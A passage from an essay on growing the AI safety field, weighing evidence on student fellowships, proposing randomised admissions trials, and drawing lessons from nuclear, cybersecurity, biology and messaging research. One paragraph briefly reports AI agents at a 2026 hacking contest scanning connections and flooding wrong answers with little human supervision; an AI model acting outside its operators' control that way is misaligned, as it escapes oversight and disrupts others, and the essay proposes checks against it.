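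ESPR, the Cambridge group, 80,000 Hours and all three internship hosts could each count Nanda as a success, so a funder who added up their reports would count six careers instead of one. He may have needed all six, or he might have found another way in, since he was already reading about the subject at 14. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks her friends at Oxford may have sped her up by about six months. That could be valuable if transformative AI is close, but it is far less than a whole career.

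### A cost-effectiveness model from 2023

In *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), the Center for AI Safety tried to compare student programmes using a common unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as making models resist deliberately misleading inputs. Work counts for more if the topic is more relevant or the researcher more able, and for less if it is done later.

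In a simple example of the model, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, so each is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Without the programme they would all have worked on something irrelevant to safety, so the programme gets credit for the full 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

For real programmes, the Center's staff added estimates of students' ability, their chance of entering a good doctoral programme, how relevant their research would be with and without the programme, and how long they would stay in AI. The staff also assumed that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, mainly because they expected the field to become more crowded.

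| Programme | Budget | QARYs per $1 million before allowing for delay, productivity and dropout | Final QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Group at a top university | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 |

For comparison, paying an exceptionally productive scientist to switch to safety research for a year was estimated at 170 per million dollars. Atlas did badly partly because it cost so much per person and partly because its participants were so young. If research loses 20% of its remaining value with each year of delay, research ten years away keeps only 11%. The university group lost less to delay because it included doctoral students, who would start sooner.

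The model takes the effect of early contact on careers as an input, so it can't be used to test whether that effect exists. The Center's staff had to guess what participants would do with and without each programme. They say they made most of their assumptions "following a short moment of thought" and hadn't discussed the Atlas figures with its main organisers. The model is more useful for seeing which guesses matter. Its figures imply that Atlas cost about $80,000 per participant, over 700 times Leaf's $110. If a Leaf student gained only a hundredth as much as an Atlas fellow, Leaf would still be about seven times as cost-effective. The low score for Atlas is therefore an argument against expensive programmes for teenagers, but it is little evidence about cheap ones.

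### What an 80% success rate leaves out

MATS, which takes people at a later stage of the pipeline, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety or security. Part of that figure reflects whom MATS admits rather than the programme's effect. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, some 600 reached the last stage and roughly 120 received offers. People who get through that selection are talented and already keen on the field. If 60% of the alumni would have found safety jobs anyway, MATS raised the share by 20 percentage points, and if 75% would have, it raised it by five.

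Surveys of alumni also miss people who don't reply. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 72 alumni of the first four programmes, or 46% of the total, completed a survey in 2024, and that 78% of them were working on alignment or related research. That is 56 people out of about 157 alumni. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range.

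A larger survey in 2025 had 123 respondents. MATS describes them as skewed towards engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. The reported share of alumni at AI safety organisations is also inconsistent, at between 83% and 100% of each cohort in a table but 50% to 80% or more in the accompanying text.

In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research tried to count only people the programme had converted, so it left out participants who thought they were already heading for safety research before they joined. AI Safety Camp brings newcomers together to work on research projects in teams. If the camp converted none of the people who didn't answer the survey, its rate was 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Arb thought 7.9% was more reasonable and expected a future camp to convert 5% to 10%. MATS is longer, better funded and more selective, so it may well convert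 more people than the camp does. But much of the gap between 80% and 8% exists because Arb counted only converts.

Counting careers can also understate a programme's value, because it misses the organisations a programme helps create. Marius Hobbhahn was already doing safety research on a grant before he joined MATS, so he would probably have stayed in the field without it. But he says that Apollo Research definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, because it gave him time to develop his ideas and find his first colleagues.

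### Do new ideas need new people?

Some people also want young recruits because they believe older ones can't change their minds. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If this idea, known as Planck's principle, is right, a field that recruits mostly experienced people may be slow to notice its mistakes.

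*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar specialities whose leading figures lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published much less in the speciality. People who had never worked with the scientist published roughly 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. These outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the scientist, and fewer of them entered specialities where the scientist's allies still had influence over journals and grants.

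Since the timing of an early death has little to do with the state of a field, this is good evidence that a dominant person can hold a speciality back. It is weaker evidence about age, because Azoulay and his colleagues compared collaborators with outsiders, who are not necessarily young.

Direct evidence on age gives Planck little support. *Planck's Principle* (David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, 1978) examined how 67 British scientists responded to Darwin's theory of evolution. The holdouts were somewhat older, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted it. *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (Peter Messeri, 1988) found that older geologists were, if anything, quicker to adopt plate tectonics while it was still controversial, perhaps because they had less to lose. Both samples were small. Both theories also turned out to be right,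 so neither study shows which age group is better at resisting a bad idea.

AI safety can get new ideas by recruiting outsiders of any age, provided they can find funding and attention without the approval of the field's leading figures. A 22-year-old whose job depends on a reference from a famous mentor may be less free to disagree than a professor with tenure. Having several independent funders would probably produce more new ideas than lowering the field's average age.

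### A trial that could settle the question

AI safety programmes turn away many people they find hard to distinguish from those they accept, so they could run a randomised trial with little sacrifice. MATS, for example, could give 90 of its 120 places to the candidates its mentors rank highest, as it does now. The next 60 would enter a lottery for the remaining 30 places. Mentors would lose little, since they can't be sure which of these 60 candidates are better, and the lottery would make the winners and losers similar on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

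Before the draw, all 60 would describe their plans, their experience and any other offers. Researchers would then compare everyone who won a place with everyone who didn't, counting winners who declined as winners, because leaving them out would reintroduce selection bias. They would publish their method in advance and check both groups after one, two, five and ten years. Kairos's method of tracing former participants, which doesn't depend on survey responses, would work here if the staff who checked the results didn't know who had won.

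The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. If *p* is the share of losers who end up working in the field and *q* the share of winners, a trial with the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm) needs about

7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

people in each group. The shares in the table are hypothetical.

| Programme | Share in the field without a place | Share with a place | People needed in each group |
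|---|---|---|---|
| Research fellowship, large effect | 30% | 50% | 90 |
| Research fellowship, smaller effect | 30% | 40% | 350 |
| Course for school pupils | 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| Course for school pupils, smaller effect | 1% | 2% | 2,310 |

MATS would need three cohorts to detect the large effect and twelve to detect the smaller one. SPAR has more than 500 places a round and could detect the smaller effect in about two years by filling 100 of them by lottery each round. To run the lottery, each mentor could name two acceptable candidates for a project's last place and toss a coin to choose between them. If Leaf and Non-Trivial filled 400 of their planned 1,600 places a year by lottery, they would need three years to find out whether their courses doubled a 2% chance.

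Researchers should also measure how valuable the careers are. A panel of experienced researchers who didn't know who had won could rate each person's work after five years, and jobs that make AI more powerful should be counted separately. The value of what people gave up matters too. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* asked why someone with a decade's experience feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety. Rare successes will remain hard to measure. If one fellow in a hundred founds something like Apollo Research, a group of 90 will probably contain one or none, whether or not the programme works.

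Many applicants who aren't selected will get into another fellowship, so the trial would measure the benefit of MATS over the next best option. A funder needs to know this before expanding MATS, but it would understate the value of having fellowships at all.

People who win a fellowship place may also take jobs that those who missed out would otherwise have had. If a shortage of supervisors fixes the number of junior posts, a fellowship could greatly help the people who attend it without adding anyone to the field. To detect this, researchers would have to randomise whole universities or other large units instead of individuals. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, for example, could draw lots to decide which universities without an AI safety group to approach first, then count how many students from each university enter the field. The count would include students who enter the field because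 of a friend in the group. It would not detect a graduate of one university taking a job from a graduate of another, which would show up only in the total number of people employed in the field.

Results for school pupils would come slowly. Cohodes and her colleagues enrolled their first students in 2014 and published in 2022, and they measured degrees, not careers. A similar trial that began next summer might report on careers in the mid-2030s. People who expect transformative AI later than that have time to wait for the results. Those who expect it much sooner already have little reason to fund courses for 15-year-olds.

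MATS could get a rough answer about fellowships much sooner from its existing records. In summer 2026, its mentors ranked their applicants and put the next names on waiting lists. MATS could compare the last applicant each mentor accepted with the first who never got a place. This would be less reliable than a lottery, since mentors presumably had reasons for their rankings, but it would provide a comparison group without changing the admissions process.

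## What nuclear, cybersecurity and biology show about renewing a field

Trials of AI safety programmes would take years, but other fields have already tried much of what AI safety is trying. Opponents of nuclear weapons built a mass movement. Nuclear power companies had to replace an ageing workforce after construction almost stopped, the US government paid students to study cybersecurity, and biologists built safety checks into a student competition. None of these efforts had a control group, so it is hard to say what they caused. But they lasted long enough to run into problems that a short trial could miss, such as an employer that stops hiring.

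### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could understand this "freeze" without technical training, and they could work for it by getting it onto town and state ballots. On 12 June 1982 about 750,000 people rallied for disarmament in New York's Central Park. Polls the next year found about 72% of respondents in favour of a freeze and 20% against, as Clarke (2026) recounts in *Engaging the Younger Generations*, an essay written during an internship at the Arms Control Association.

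The movement had less success at changing who governed. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won re-election by a landslide the following year. In 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap a class of missiles, and people still argue about how much credit the protesters deserve. When the Cold War ended, the danger seemed to have passed, and most of the movement's supporters drifted away, although thousands of warheads remained. Funders left too, including the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied roughly half of the foundation money for nuclear policy work and announced in 2021 that it would leave the field.

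Arms-control organisations are now trying to win young people back. The United Nations started its Youth4Disarmament initiative in 2019, and the body that prepares for a global ban on nuclear tests has had a youth group since 2016. Both offer training, events and contact with diplomats, but the field still has few jobs for young people who want to do this work for a living.

In a January 2026 poll, 72% of respondents said that removing limits on American and Russian arsenals would make the United States less secure. Clarke thinks this means public support may be approaching its old level. The poll is weaker evidence than Clarke suggests, because it asked a different question from the earlier poll, and people can think a policy is dangerous without acting against it.

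Clarke gives better advice on organising, which is to reach people through causes they already care about, such as the national debt or the environment, and to give them local goals. The essay's model is the campaign against data centres, which blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, although the delayed projects may still go ahead. In a University of Virginia study that Clarke cites, 75% of people aged 18 to 30 opposed a new data centre in their area, a higher share than in any other age group. This is some evidence that AI campaigners could reach young people through the issue of data centres.

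Those campaigners should also expect the problem the freeze movement had later, because a pause in AI development or a popular new law could convince supporters that the danger is over. After such a victory, members will need something to do, such as checking whether companies publish the safety plans that California's SB 53 requires. AI should be harder to forget than nuclear weapons, because most young Americans use a chatbot, while hardly anyone ever sees a warhead.

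### Nuclear power after construction stopped

American utilities finished none of the reactors they ordered between the mid-1970s and the late 2000s. The existing plants still needed engineers, operators and inspectors for decades, but students saw an industry with no future and chose other subjects. In 2000, a Nuclear Energy Agency survey of 16 countries, *Nuclear Education and Training: Cause for Concern?*, found fewer courses and students, and ageing lecturers and equipment.

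The US Department of Energy paid for scholarships, fellowships and university research reactors. Undergraduate enrolment in nuclear engineering, which had fallen to roughly 500 in the late 1990s, passed 1,500 by 2005. The department had aimed to reach 1,500 by 2015, and because it met the target early, it proposed ending the programme in its 2007 budget. Congress continued some of the funding. The department made the mistake of treating recruitment as a task it could finish, as NASA did when it hired in bursts. It is unclear how much of the recovery the scholarships caused, because utilities had begun to talk about building reactors again and students could expect jobs.

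The International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the other half of the problem, which was how to keep what older staff knew. In 2006 it published a method that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, had developed to decide whose knowledge to save first. Managers give each employee two scores from 1 to 5, one for how soon the person will retire and one for how hard the person's knowledge would be to replace, and then multiply them:

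risk of knowledge loss = retirement score × position score.

An engineer who will retire within a year and is the only person who understands a safety system scores 5 for closeness to retirement and 5 for difficulty of replacement. Multiplied, these give 25, so managers should act at once. They might hire a successor early, record how the engineer diagnoses faults, or redesign the system so that nobody needs the knowledge. For an equally irreplaceable engineer six years from retirement, the score is 5 and managers can wait.

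An AI safety team could do this exercise in an afternoon, but the first score would have to cover people who leave for other jobs. Turnover is so high that nearly everyone would score near the top, so the result would depend mostly on the position score. The team should worry about anyone whose job nobody else can do, including a 24-year-old who joined last year.

The nuclear industry still has an ageing workforce. In its 2025 report on energy employment, the International Energy Agency counted about 1.7 nuclear workers near retirement for every new entrant. The ratio might have been higher without the scholarships and knowledge programmes, but it shows how long a recruitment gap can last.

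Regulators don't let a nuclear reactor run without licensed operators, so its owner has to train and pay them even when the industry is unpopular. AI safety teams have no such protection, and companies can shrink them whenever they like. Illinois's requirement for outside audits should create some jobs that don't depend on a company's goodwill or a foundation's interest, and similar laws elsewhere would give students a better reason to train for this work.

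### Competitions for young hackers

Cybersecurity has recruited school students for longer than AI safety has, and on a much larger scale. Its best-known contests are "capture the flag" games, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text. Carnegie Mellon University started one called picoCTF in 2013, with about 6,600 students and teachers. CyberPatriot, run by the Air & Space Forces Association, asks school teams to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems. Britain's CyberFirst programme combined school courses and a girls' contest with university bursaries and paid summer placements.

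| American programme | What it offers | Recent participation |
|---|---|---|
| picoCTF | Online hacking contest open to anyone | 14,286 competitors in 2026, including 4,338 school pupils |
| CyberPatriot | Team contest in defending computers | Nearly 5,000 teams in 2025–26 |
| GenCyber | Summer camps for pupils and teachers | About 1,900 people in 2024; suspended in 2025 |
| Scholarship for Service | Tuition and a stipend in return for government work | 6,146 students from 2001 to October 2025 |

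These numbers measure interest, which can fall. The Air & Space Forces Association's *AFA Announces CyberPatriot 18 National Finalists* (2026) gives a total more than a fifth below the 6,387 teams reported in the association's earlier *CyberPatriot Breaks Records Again*. There is also little evidence of how many players later work in security. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU's picoCTF Seeks To Make Cybersecurity Education More Accessible* mentions past contributors who joined Google's Project Zero, an elite team that hunts for software flaws, and participants who left school or college early for security careers. It gives no career figures for the hundreds of thousands of other users.

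A contest can still be useful if it finds unnoticed talent, but AI has made that much harder. Kearns, Jones and colleagues compared six years of picoCTF results in *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026). The median time before anyone solved a hard problem fell from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to five minutes in 2026. The share of competitors solving a typical hard problem rose from 5–7% to over 18%, and half of American school teams solved at least one, up from about a fifth a year earlier. The top 50 teams all got full marks, so the organisers could rank them only by speed.

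Kearns and colleagues couldn't see which tools people used, but they think AI help is the most likely cause of the sudden jump, which is hard to explain any other way. They also found that only 41% of players who returned after 2023 improved their ranking, compared with 84% of players who returned before AI tools were common. This doesn't show that the later group learned less, because a player's ranking also depends on how well others do, and the newcomers had become far stronger.

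AI safety programmes that choose people with take-home tests or online research contests have the same problem. They could keep the contest as a cheap way to get people interested, then ask the finalists to explain their solutions to someone who can interrupt. They could also give finalists an AI's flawed answer and see who spots the error, since checking AI output is a growing part of the job.

### Scholarships repaid with public service

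The US government's CyberCorps Scholarship for Service goes further than a contest because it is meant to lead to a job. It pays tuition and a stipend for up to three years. In return, graduates must do approved cybersecurity work, mostly in government, for as long as they held the scholarship. They have 18 months to start. If they miss the deadline without an extension or a waiver, they must repay the scholarship or it becomes a loan.

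For two decades this worked well. The programme grew from 31 students in 2001 to more than a thousand a year, and the National Security Agency alone hired 846 graduates. The National Science Foundation, which runs the programme, gives a placement rate of 95.3% in its *CyberCorps Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026). That rate leaves out 410 graduates who were still looking and had not reached their deadline, and counting them as unplaced lowers it to 88%. Many of them may yet find a post, but leaving them out hides a recent change. Among students who enrolled in 2020 and 2021, 413 had found a post by October 2025 and 133 were still looking.

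Graduates often stayed longer than the scholarship required. NSF surveyed 440 who had finished their service one to eight years earlier, and just over half had spent at least three years in their first post, which is the longest service the scholarship requires. The share who stayed in government that long may be higher, because the survey counted moving to a different job in the same agency as leaving. In a separate evaluation, 72% of supervisors rated scholarship graduates above comparable colleagues. The ratings may reflect whom the universities selected more than what they taught, but either would help a government short of skilled staff.

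The programme was vulnerable because it depended on the government to keep hiring. At the annual job fair in January 2025, 946 students met 338 agency representatives, compared with 835 students and 426 representatives a year earlier. Agencies including NASA began cancelling job offers the next month, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). Officials then cancelled the next in-person fair and advised students to "get creative". One student in Indiana, who already owed more than $100,000, faced another $150,000 of debt and no longer wanted to work for the government. About 250 scholars organised privately, and many looked for legal help.

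If a student estimates a 5% chance of missing the deadline and having to repay $150,000, the expected debt is $7,500, a small price for a free degree. If the chance rises to 25%, the expected debt is $37,500, and the student bears a risk that only the government can control. A former White House official told Route Fifty that professors might also become reluctant to nominate students, which would hurt recruitment long after hiring resumed.

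In February 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, told scholars it would have 100 summer internships. By April it had cancelled them, as CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* reports. The government's personnel office planned to give graduates more time and said it was confident of placing nearly all of them within a couple of months.

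The next month, officials redirected the scholarship towards AI and told universities that students enrolling now would be unemployable without a significant AI background. Existing scholars learned they were now in a "legacy" programme. One complained in CyberScoop's *Trump officials are steering a cybersecurity scholarship program toward AI* that almost all the scholars' universities had discouraged them from using AI.

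Young people are still interested in the work itself. In July the Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early after receiving over 15,000 (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Yet when the head of the federal personnel office urged students in Texas in November to consider federal careers, the response was less enthusiastic (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest*). Applying for a specific paid post takes little commitment, but planning a career around an employer takes trust, and the government had just lost a lot of it.

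Even willing recruits have to wait for clearance. CISA had about 250 prospective hires awaiting it in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). In an earlier study by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, professors who run the scholarship asked for shorter clearance times. They also wanted the government to judge the programme by more than whether every graduate got a federal job.

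A service scholarship could help AI safety, especially by getting technically trained people into regulators and other public bodies that can't match company salaries. The redesigned CyberCorps may already help, since NSF wants the program's students to learn how to make AI systems secure as well as how to use them. Anyone who copies the model should change the contract so that graduates who turn down a suitable job repay the money, but those who never receive an offer don't have to. The scholarship should also accept work at several kinds of employer, including nonprofits and state governments, so that one hiring freeze can't leave a whole year of graduates without a qualifying job.

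### Safety checks inside a biology competition

The International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition began in 2004 with five student teams and now attracts hundreds from around the world each year. Teams engineer living cells to do something useful, such as detect a pollutant. Many of the students are undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and some are still at school.

iGEM makes safety review a condition of taking part. Teams describe their project, their laboratory and the risks on forms that specialists check. The organisers keep a list of organisms and genetic parts that teams can use freely, and a team that wants anything else must get permission before starting the work. Teams that break the rules can be disqualified. Judges also look at how a team has considered the effects of its project on other people, so a careless team loses more than a tick on a form.

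iGEM reaches people a biosecurity course would miss. Students join to build something and have to think about misuse as they do, and most will go on to ordinary careers in biology, where the habit may be useful. This approach responds to the worry that recruiting talented young people into AI safety produces capabilities researchers, because it aims to make the builders more careful too. The evidence is thin, because nobody has compared former iGEM students with similar biologists to see whether they work more safely ten years later. Some teams surely treat the safety forms as paperwork.

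AI competitions could copy the idea quite easily, and may need to. At picoCTF in 2026, some competitors released AI agents that scanned for open connections and submitted wrong answers faster than any human could. Kearns and colleagues suspect that several of these competitors couldn't fully supervise their agents. A contest could ask each team to state in advance what its agent may access and how the team will monitor and stop it. Organisers would have to check some of the responses, as iGEM's reviewers do. This would be harder for AI contests in one respect, because a team can change an agent in minutes, while an organism takes time to order and grow.

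Biology also has fellowships for people who want to specialise in preventing deliberate or accidental outbreaks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has run a part-time one for emerging leaders since 2012. Fellows come from government, medicine, industry and research, and meet for workshops while keeping their jobs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative runs a competition in which teams of young people write policy papers, and has sent winners to meetings on the treaty that bans biological weapons. Some alumni of both programmes hold influential posts, though, as with MATS, much of that may reflect who was selected. The fellowship's part-time format is the feature most worth copying, because it would suit people like Ruth, the aircraft-engine manager.

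### How small fields grew

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, is the best collection of comparisons. Muehlhauser was looking for lessons for AI safety and concluded that the obvious methods often work. Funders who want an academic field usually pay for fellowships, conferences, courses and professorships, and those who want a movement pay for student clubs, local meetings and popular media.

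Bioethics is his most detailed case. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised moral questions that American doctors' organisations largely declined to answer. Philosophers and theologians took them up, and philanthropists funded research centres, fellowships and a journal for them. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% did by 1984. When courts and government commissions wanted experts, the bioethicists were ready, and their textbooks trained the next generation of doctors. Philanthropists had spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on all this by the end of the 1970s. Many doctors disliked the result and thought the newcomers too cautious about new treatments. The people a field recruits first may shape it for decades, which is a reason to recruit people who disagree with one another.

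The American conservative legal movement recruited both students and experienced people. Conservative law students founded the Federalist Society in the early 1980s, and it gave them debates, practice at running things and friends who later helped one another into jobs. Henry Manne, a law professor, taught economics to people who already had power, and by 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended his seminars. The political scientist Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser relies on, thinks that people came to both because the discussions were interesting and that the useful networks were a by-product. A university AI safety group that treats its reading group mainly as a filter for MATS applicants could lose the interesting discussions that attract people.

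Teles also credits the movement's funders with admitting failure. A 1980 report criticised almost everything they were paying for, including law firms so close to local businesses that they dropped their principles when a client's profits were at stake, and the funders moved their money over the following years. AI safety's funders have closed programmes too, but a field with one dominant funder gets few such independent reports.

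Cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building objects atom by atom) grew very slowly. Advocates of both sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and they were rude about scientists in related fields, who then kept them out. Muehlhauser is very unsure that this slowed their growth, since the ideas may have been unworkable. AI safety now has plenty of technical results, so publicity is less risky for it than it was for them. Rudeness is still a danger, especially towards AI ethics researchers, who know a lot about how AI harms people and could be allies.

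### What kept people in a field

A visible problem can draw in enormous numbers of people, but many leave when it becomes less visible unless some of them have found work on it. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who named pollution as a problem needing more government attention rose from 17% to 53%, and the first Earth Day reportedly drew 20 million people. The nuclear freeze movement had a comparable surge, but environmentalists also gained a law in 1969 that let them sue agencies for failing to study the effects of major projects, which gave lawyers and scientists work for decades. The environmental movement had two full-time lobbyists in Washington in 1969, and its twelve leading organisations had 40 by 1975. This was partly luck, since the main environmental groups had almost nothing to do with passing the law and didn't see its importance at first.

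Steady money helps, but it can't make up for unattractive jobs. The John A. Hartford Foundation spent $451 million over about three decades on geriatrics, the medical care of old people. It helped build research centres and training, and Muehlhauser judged that the effort basically worked. Yet the number of certified geriatricians in the United States fell from 10,270 in 2000 to 7,413 in 2022, as the physician Jerry Gurwitz pointed out in *JAMA*, although the country had far more old people by then. Geriatricians train for longer than general physicians and often earn less. AI safety pays some researchers well, but its short contracts could similarly put off people in their thirties.

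All these comparisons are biased towards fields that survived. Muehlhauser chose cases partly because good histories of them existed, and historians rarely write about fields that came to nothing. Suppose that 100 new fields start, 80 of them fund student clubs, and one in ten survives whether or not it has clubs. Eight of the ten survivors will have had clubs, so someone who studies only survivors could conclude that clubs help fields survive, even though they made no difference and 72 fields with clubs disappeared. Including cryonics and nanotechnology doesn't remove the bias, because both still have advocates and a literature.

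A funder could get better evidence by starting with its own records and tracing what happened next. Coefficient Giving, for example, could list every field that a few large foundations tried to start between 1980 and 2000, including forgotten ones, and record what each foundation paid for, how long the money lasted and how many people still worked in the field 20 years later. A historian could do this in a year or two.

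## Which messages and messengers reach which generation

A scholarship or a student club can attract only people who have heard of the problem, and people of different ages get their news in different places. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, has compiled its work on 18- to 24-year-olds from 2013 to 2025. The University of Oxford's *Young audiences are redefining how they consume news, new Reuters report argues* reports that this age group still follows the news but has moved from news websites to social media, video, individual creators and AI tools. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube are now their main platforms. In the institute's 2026 report, social media and chatbots are reportedly the main source of news for 52% of this age group, although respondents trust social media less than traditional media.

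People can rely on a source they don't much trust because it is the one they see. A TikTok campaign may therefore reach a 19-year-old without convincing her, while a newspaper investigation that might convince her reaches her only if somebody cuts it into a clip. Chatbots add another complication, because someone who asks one about AI risk gets the answer from a product of the companies under discussion.

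### Eighteen messages about AI risk

The most detailed test of what to say to each age group is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), published by the research group Seismic. It surveyed 1,063 American adults over two days in October 2025, using 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, with actions such as signing a petition in mind. On average, each person saw each message three or four times.

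Messages about jobs did best overall, and those about existential risk did worst. The theme of children did nearly as well as jobs, and its three messages did about equally well, so the exact wording seemed to matter less there. Wording mattered a lot for mental health, where one message lowered the result for the whole theme. Its speaker said AI was "a good therapist" until it made them doubt what was real.

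| Group | What stood out |
|---|---|
| 18–24 | Existential risk came fourth of six, better than in most groups |
| 25–34 | Responded most strongly to inequality |
| 35–44 | Paid more attention to mental health |
| 65 and over | Strongest response to children and jobs, especially among those with adult children |

Weapons of mass destruction also did well with the oldest respondents and with Trump voters. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth for the youngest. Transformer's essay on a broad movement cites Seismic for its claim that every group ranks extinction last, so the two sources are not independent.

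The age differences are less certain than the overall order. A sample that matched the adult population would contain only about 120 people aged 18 to 24, and comparing six themes across many groups will produce some differences by chance. The method also measures only which messages people prefer to the others. A message about extinction could rank last even if it would get 10 readers in 100 to sign a petition and one about jobs would get 12. Some message would also rank first even if none of them got anyone to sign.

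Respondents were also guessing how they would behave. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected that worry to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be better at getting people's attention than at getting them to sign.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why messages about extinction do badly. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they remember information better when it relates to their own lives. All three reasons come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that they apply to messages about AI. The third is relevant to generational differences, because what feels concrete depends on what someone has lived through. They argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved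 its audience partly because many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. No generation has a comparable memory of losing control of an AI.

A pilot by Wilson, who had taken a BlueDot course, offers only weak evidence against Seismic's findings. A hundred Americans each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts on catastrophic risk, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned. But 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, nobody read an unrelated text for comparison, and people who have just read a warning can easily guess what answer the writer hopes for. A story about gradually losing control scored highest, though the differences between the texts could well be chance (p = 0.18). Wilson also cites an effect size of 0.228 as proof that reading had a moderate impact, but that statistic measures how much responses differed between the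 four texts, not whether reading any of them changed minds.

A better experiment would give a comparison group an unrelated text, wait a week and then offer everyone a real petition. If 5% of the comparison group signed and a good message raised this to 8%, the usual statistical standards would require about 1,050 people in each group. Testing three messages and the unrelated text on three age groups would take about 12,700 people. At the $1.57 each that Wilson paid for the 80 strangers, they would cost about $20,000, plus the cost of following them up. That is modest compared with what the field spends on a single video.

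### Hope, fear and doing something

Climate campaigners have argued for years over whether to frighten people or encourage them. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) found that frightening pictures caught people's attention but tended to leave them feeling that the problem was distant or beyond their power. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) found that people who read good news about carbon emissions felt less at risk, which made them less motivated to act.

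A model by the communication researcher Kim Witte offers a way both results could be right. People first judge how serious a threat is and whether it could affect them. If it worries them, they consider whether they can do anything that would work. People who think they can will try to deal with the danger, while the others try to deal with their fear, perhaps by changing the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. According to this model, a message needs to give people both a reason to worry and something they believe they can do about it.

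*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 papers, mostly on health, and broadly supports Witte. Frightening messages had a modest average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and a larger one when they also told people what they could do. The review found no circumstances in which fear backfired. This is evidence against the strongest warnings that "doom" messages backfire, although few of the studies dealt with a danger that, like AI risk, one person can do little about.

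*Hope and climate change* (2012), Maria Ojala's survey of Swedish teenagers and young adults, found that those whose hope rested on things they and others could do were more likely to behave in environmentally friendly ways. Teenagers whose hope rested on denying the problem were less likely to do so. The survey can't show whether the hope or the behavior came first, since recycling may make people hopeful, but the results are a good reason not to offer teenagers simple reassurance.

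People who feel able to act don't necessarily do so. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Evoking negative emotions increased information sharing the most, by 12.1%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, but only by 2.6%. None of the approaches got people to do more of a tedious number-checking task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less.

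A campaign may conclude that fear works if it counts shares, but that nothing works if it counts effort. A 17-year-old may know how to write to her representative but doubt that anyone will read the letter, or she may believe a letter would help but never write it. Surveys about confidence would miss both problems. Campaigners need to count the letters and then find out whether they had any effect, since Sneha Revanur found that Encode's volunteers rarely changed a politician's mind by calling.

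### Who pays for AI risk videos, and what a minute costs

The field's largest attempt to reach young people is now through video, and donors pay for most of it. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, has received about $4.4 million in grants. Robert Miles, one of the first people to make videos about AI safety, has received about $300,000 from a charitable fund. The podcast Cognitive Revolution, by contrast, covers much of its cost with advertising and sponsorship. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* pays creators to make YouTube explainers, TikTok news and newsletters about AI risk, and requires them to tell their audience who paid. This disclosure is important because so many young people get their news from individual creators, and viewers follow creators partly because they seem independent.

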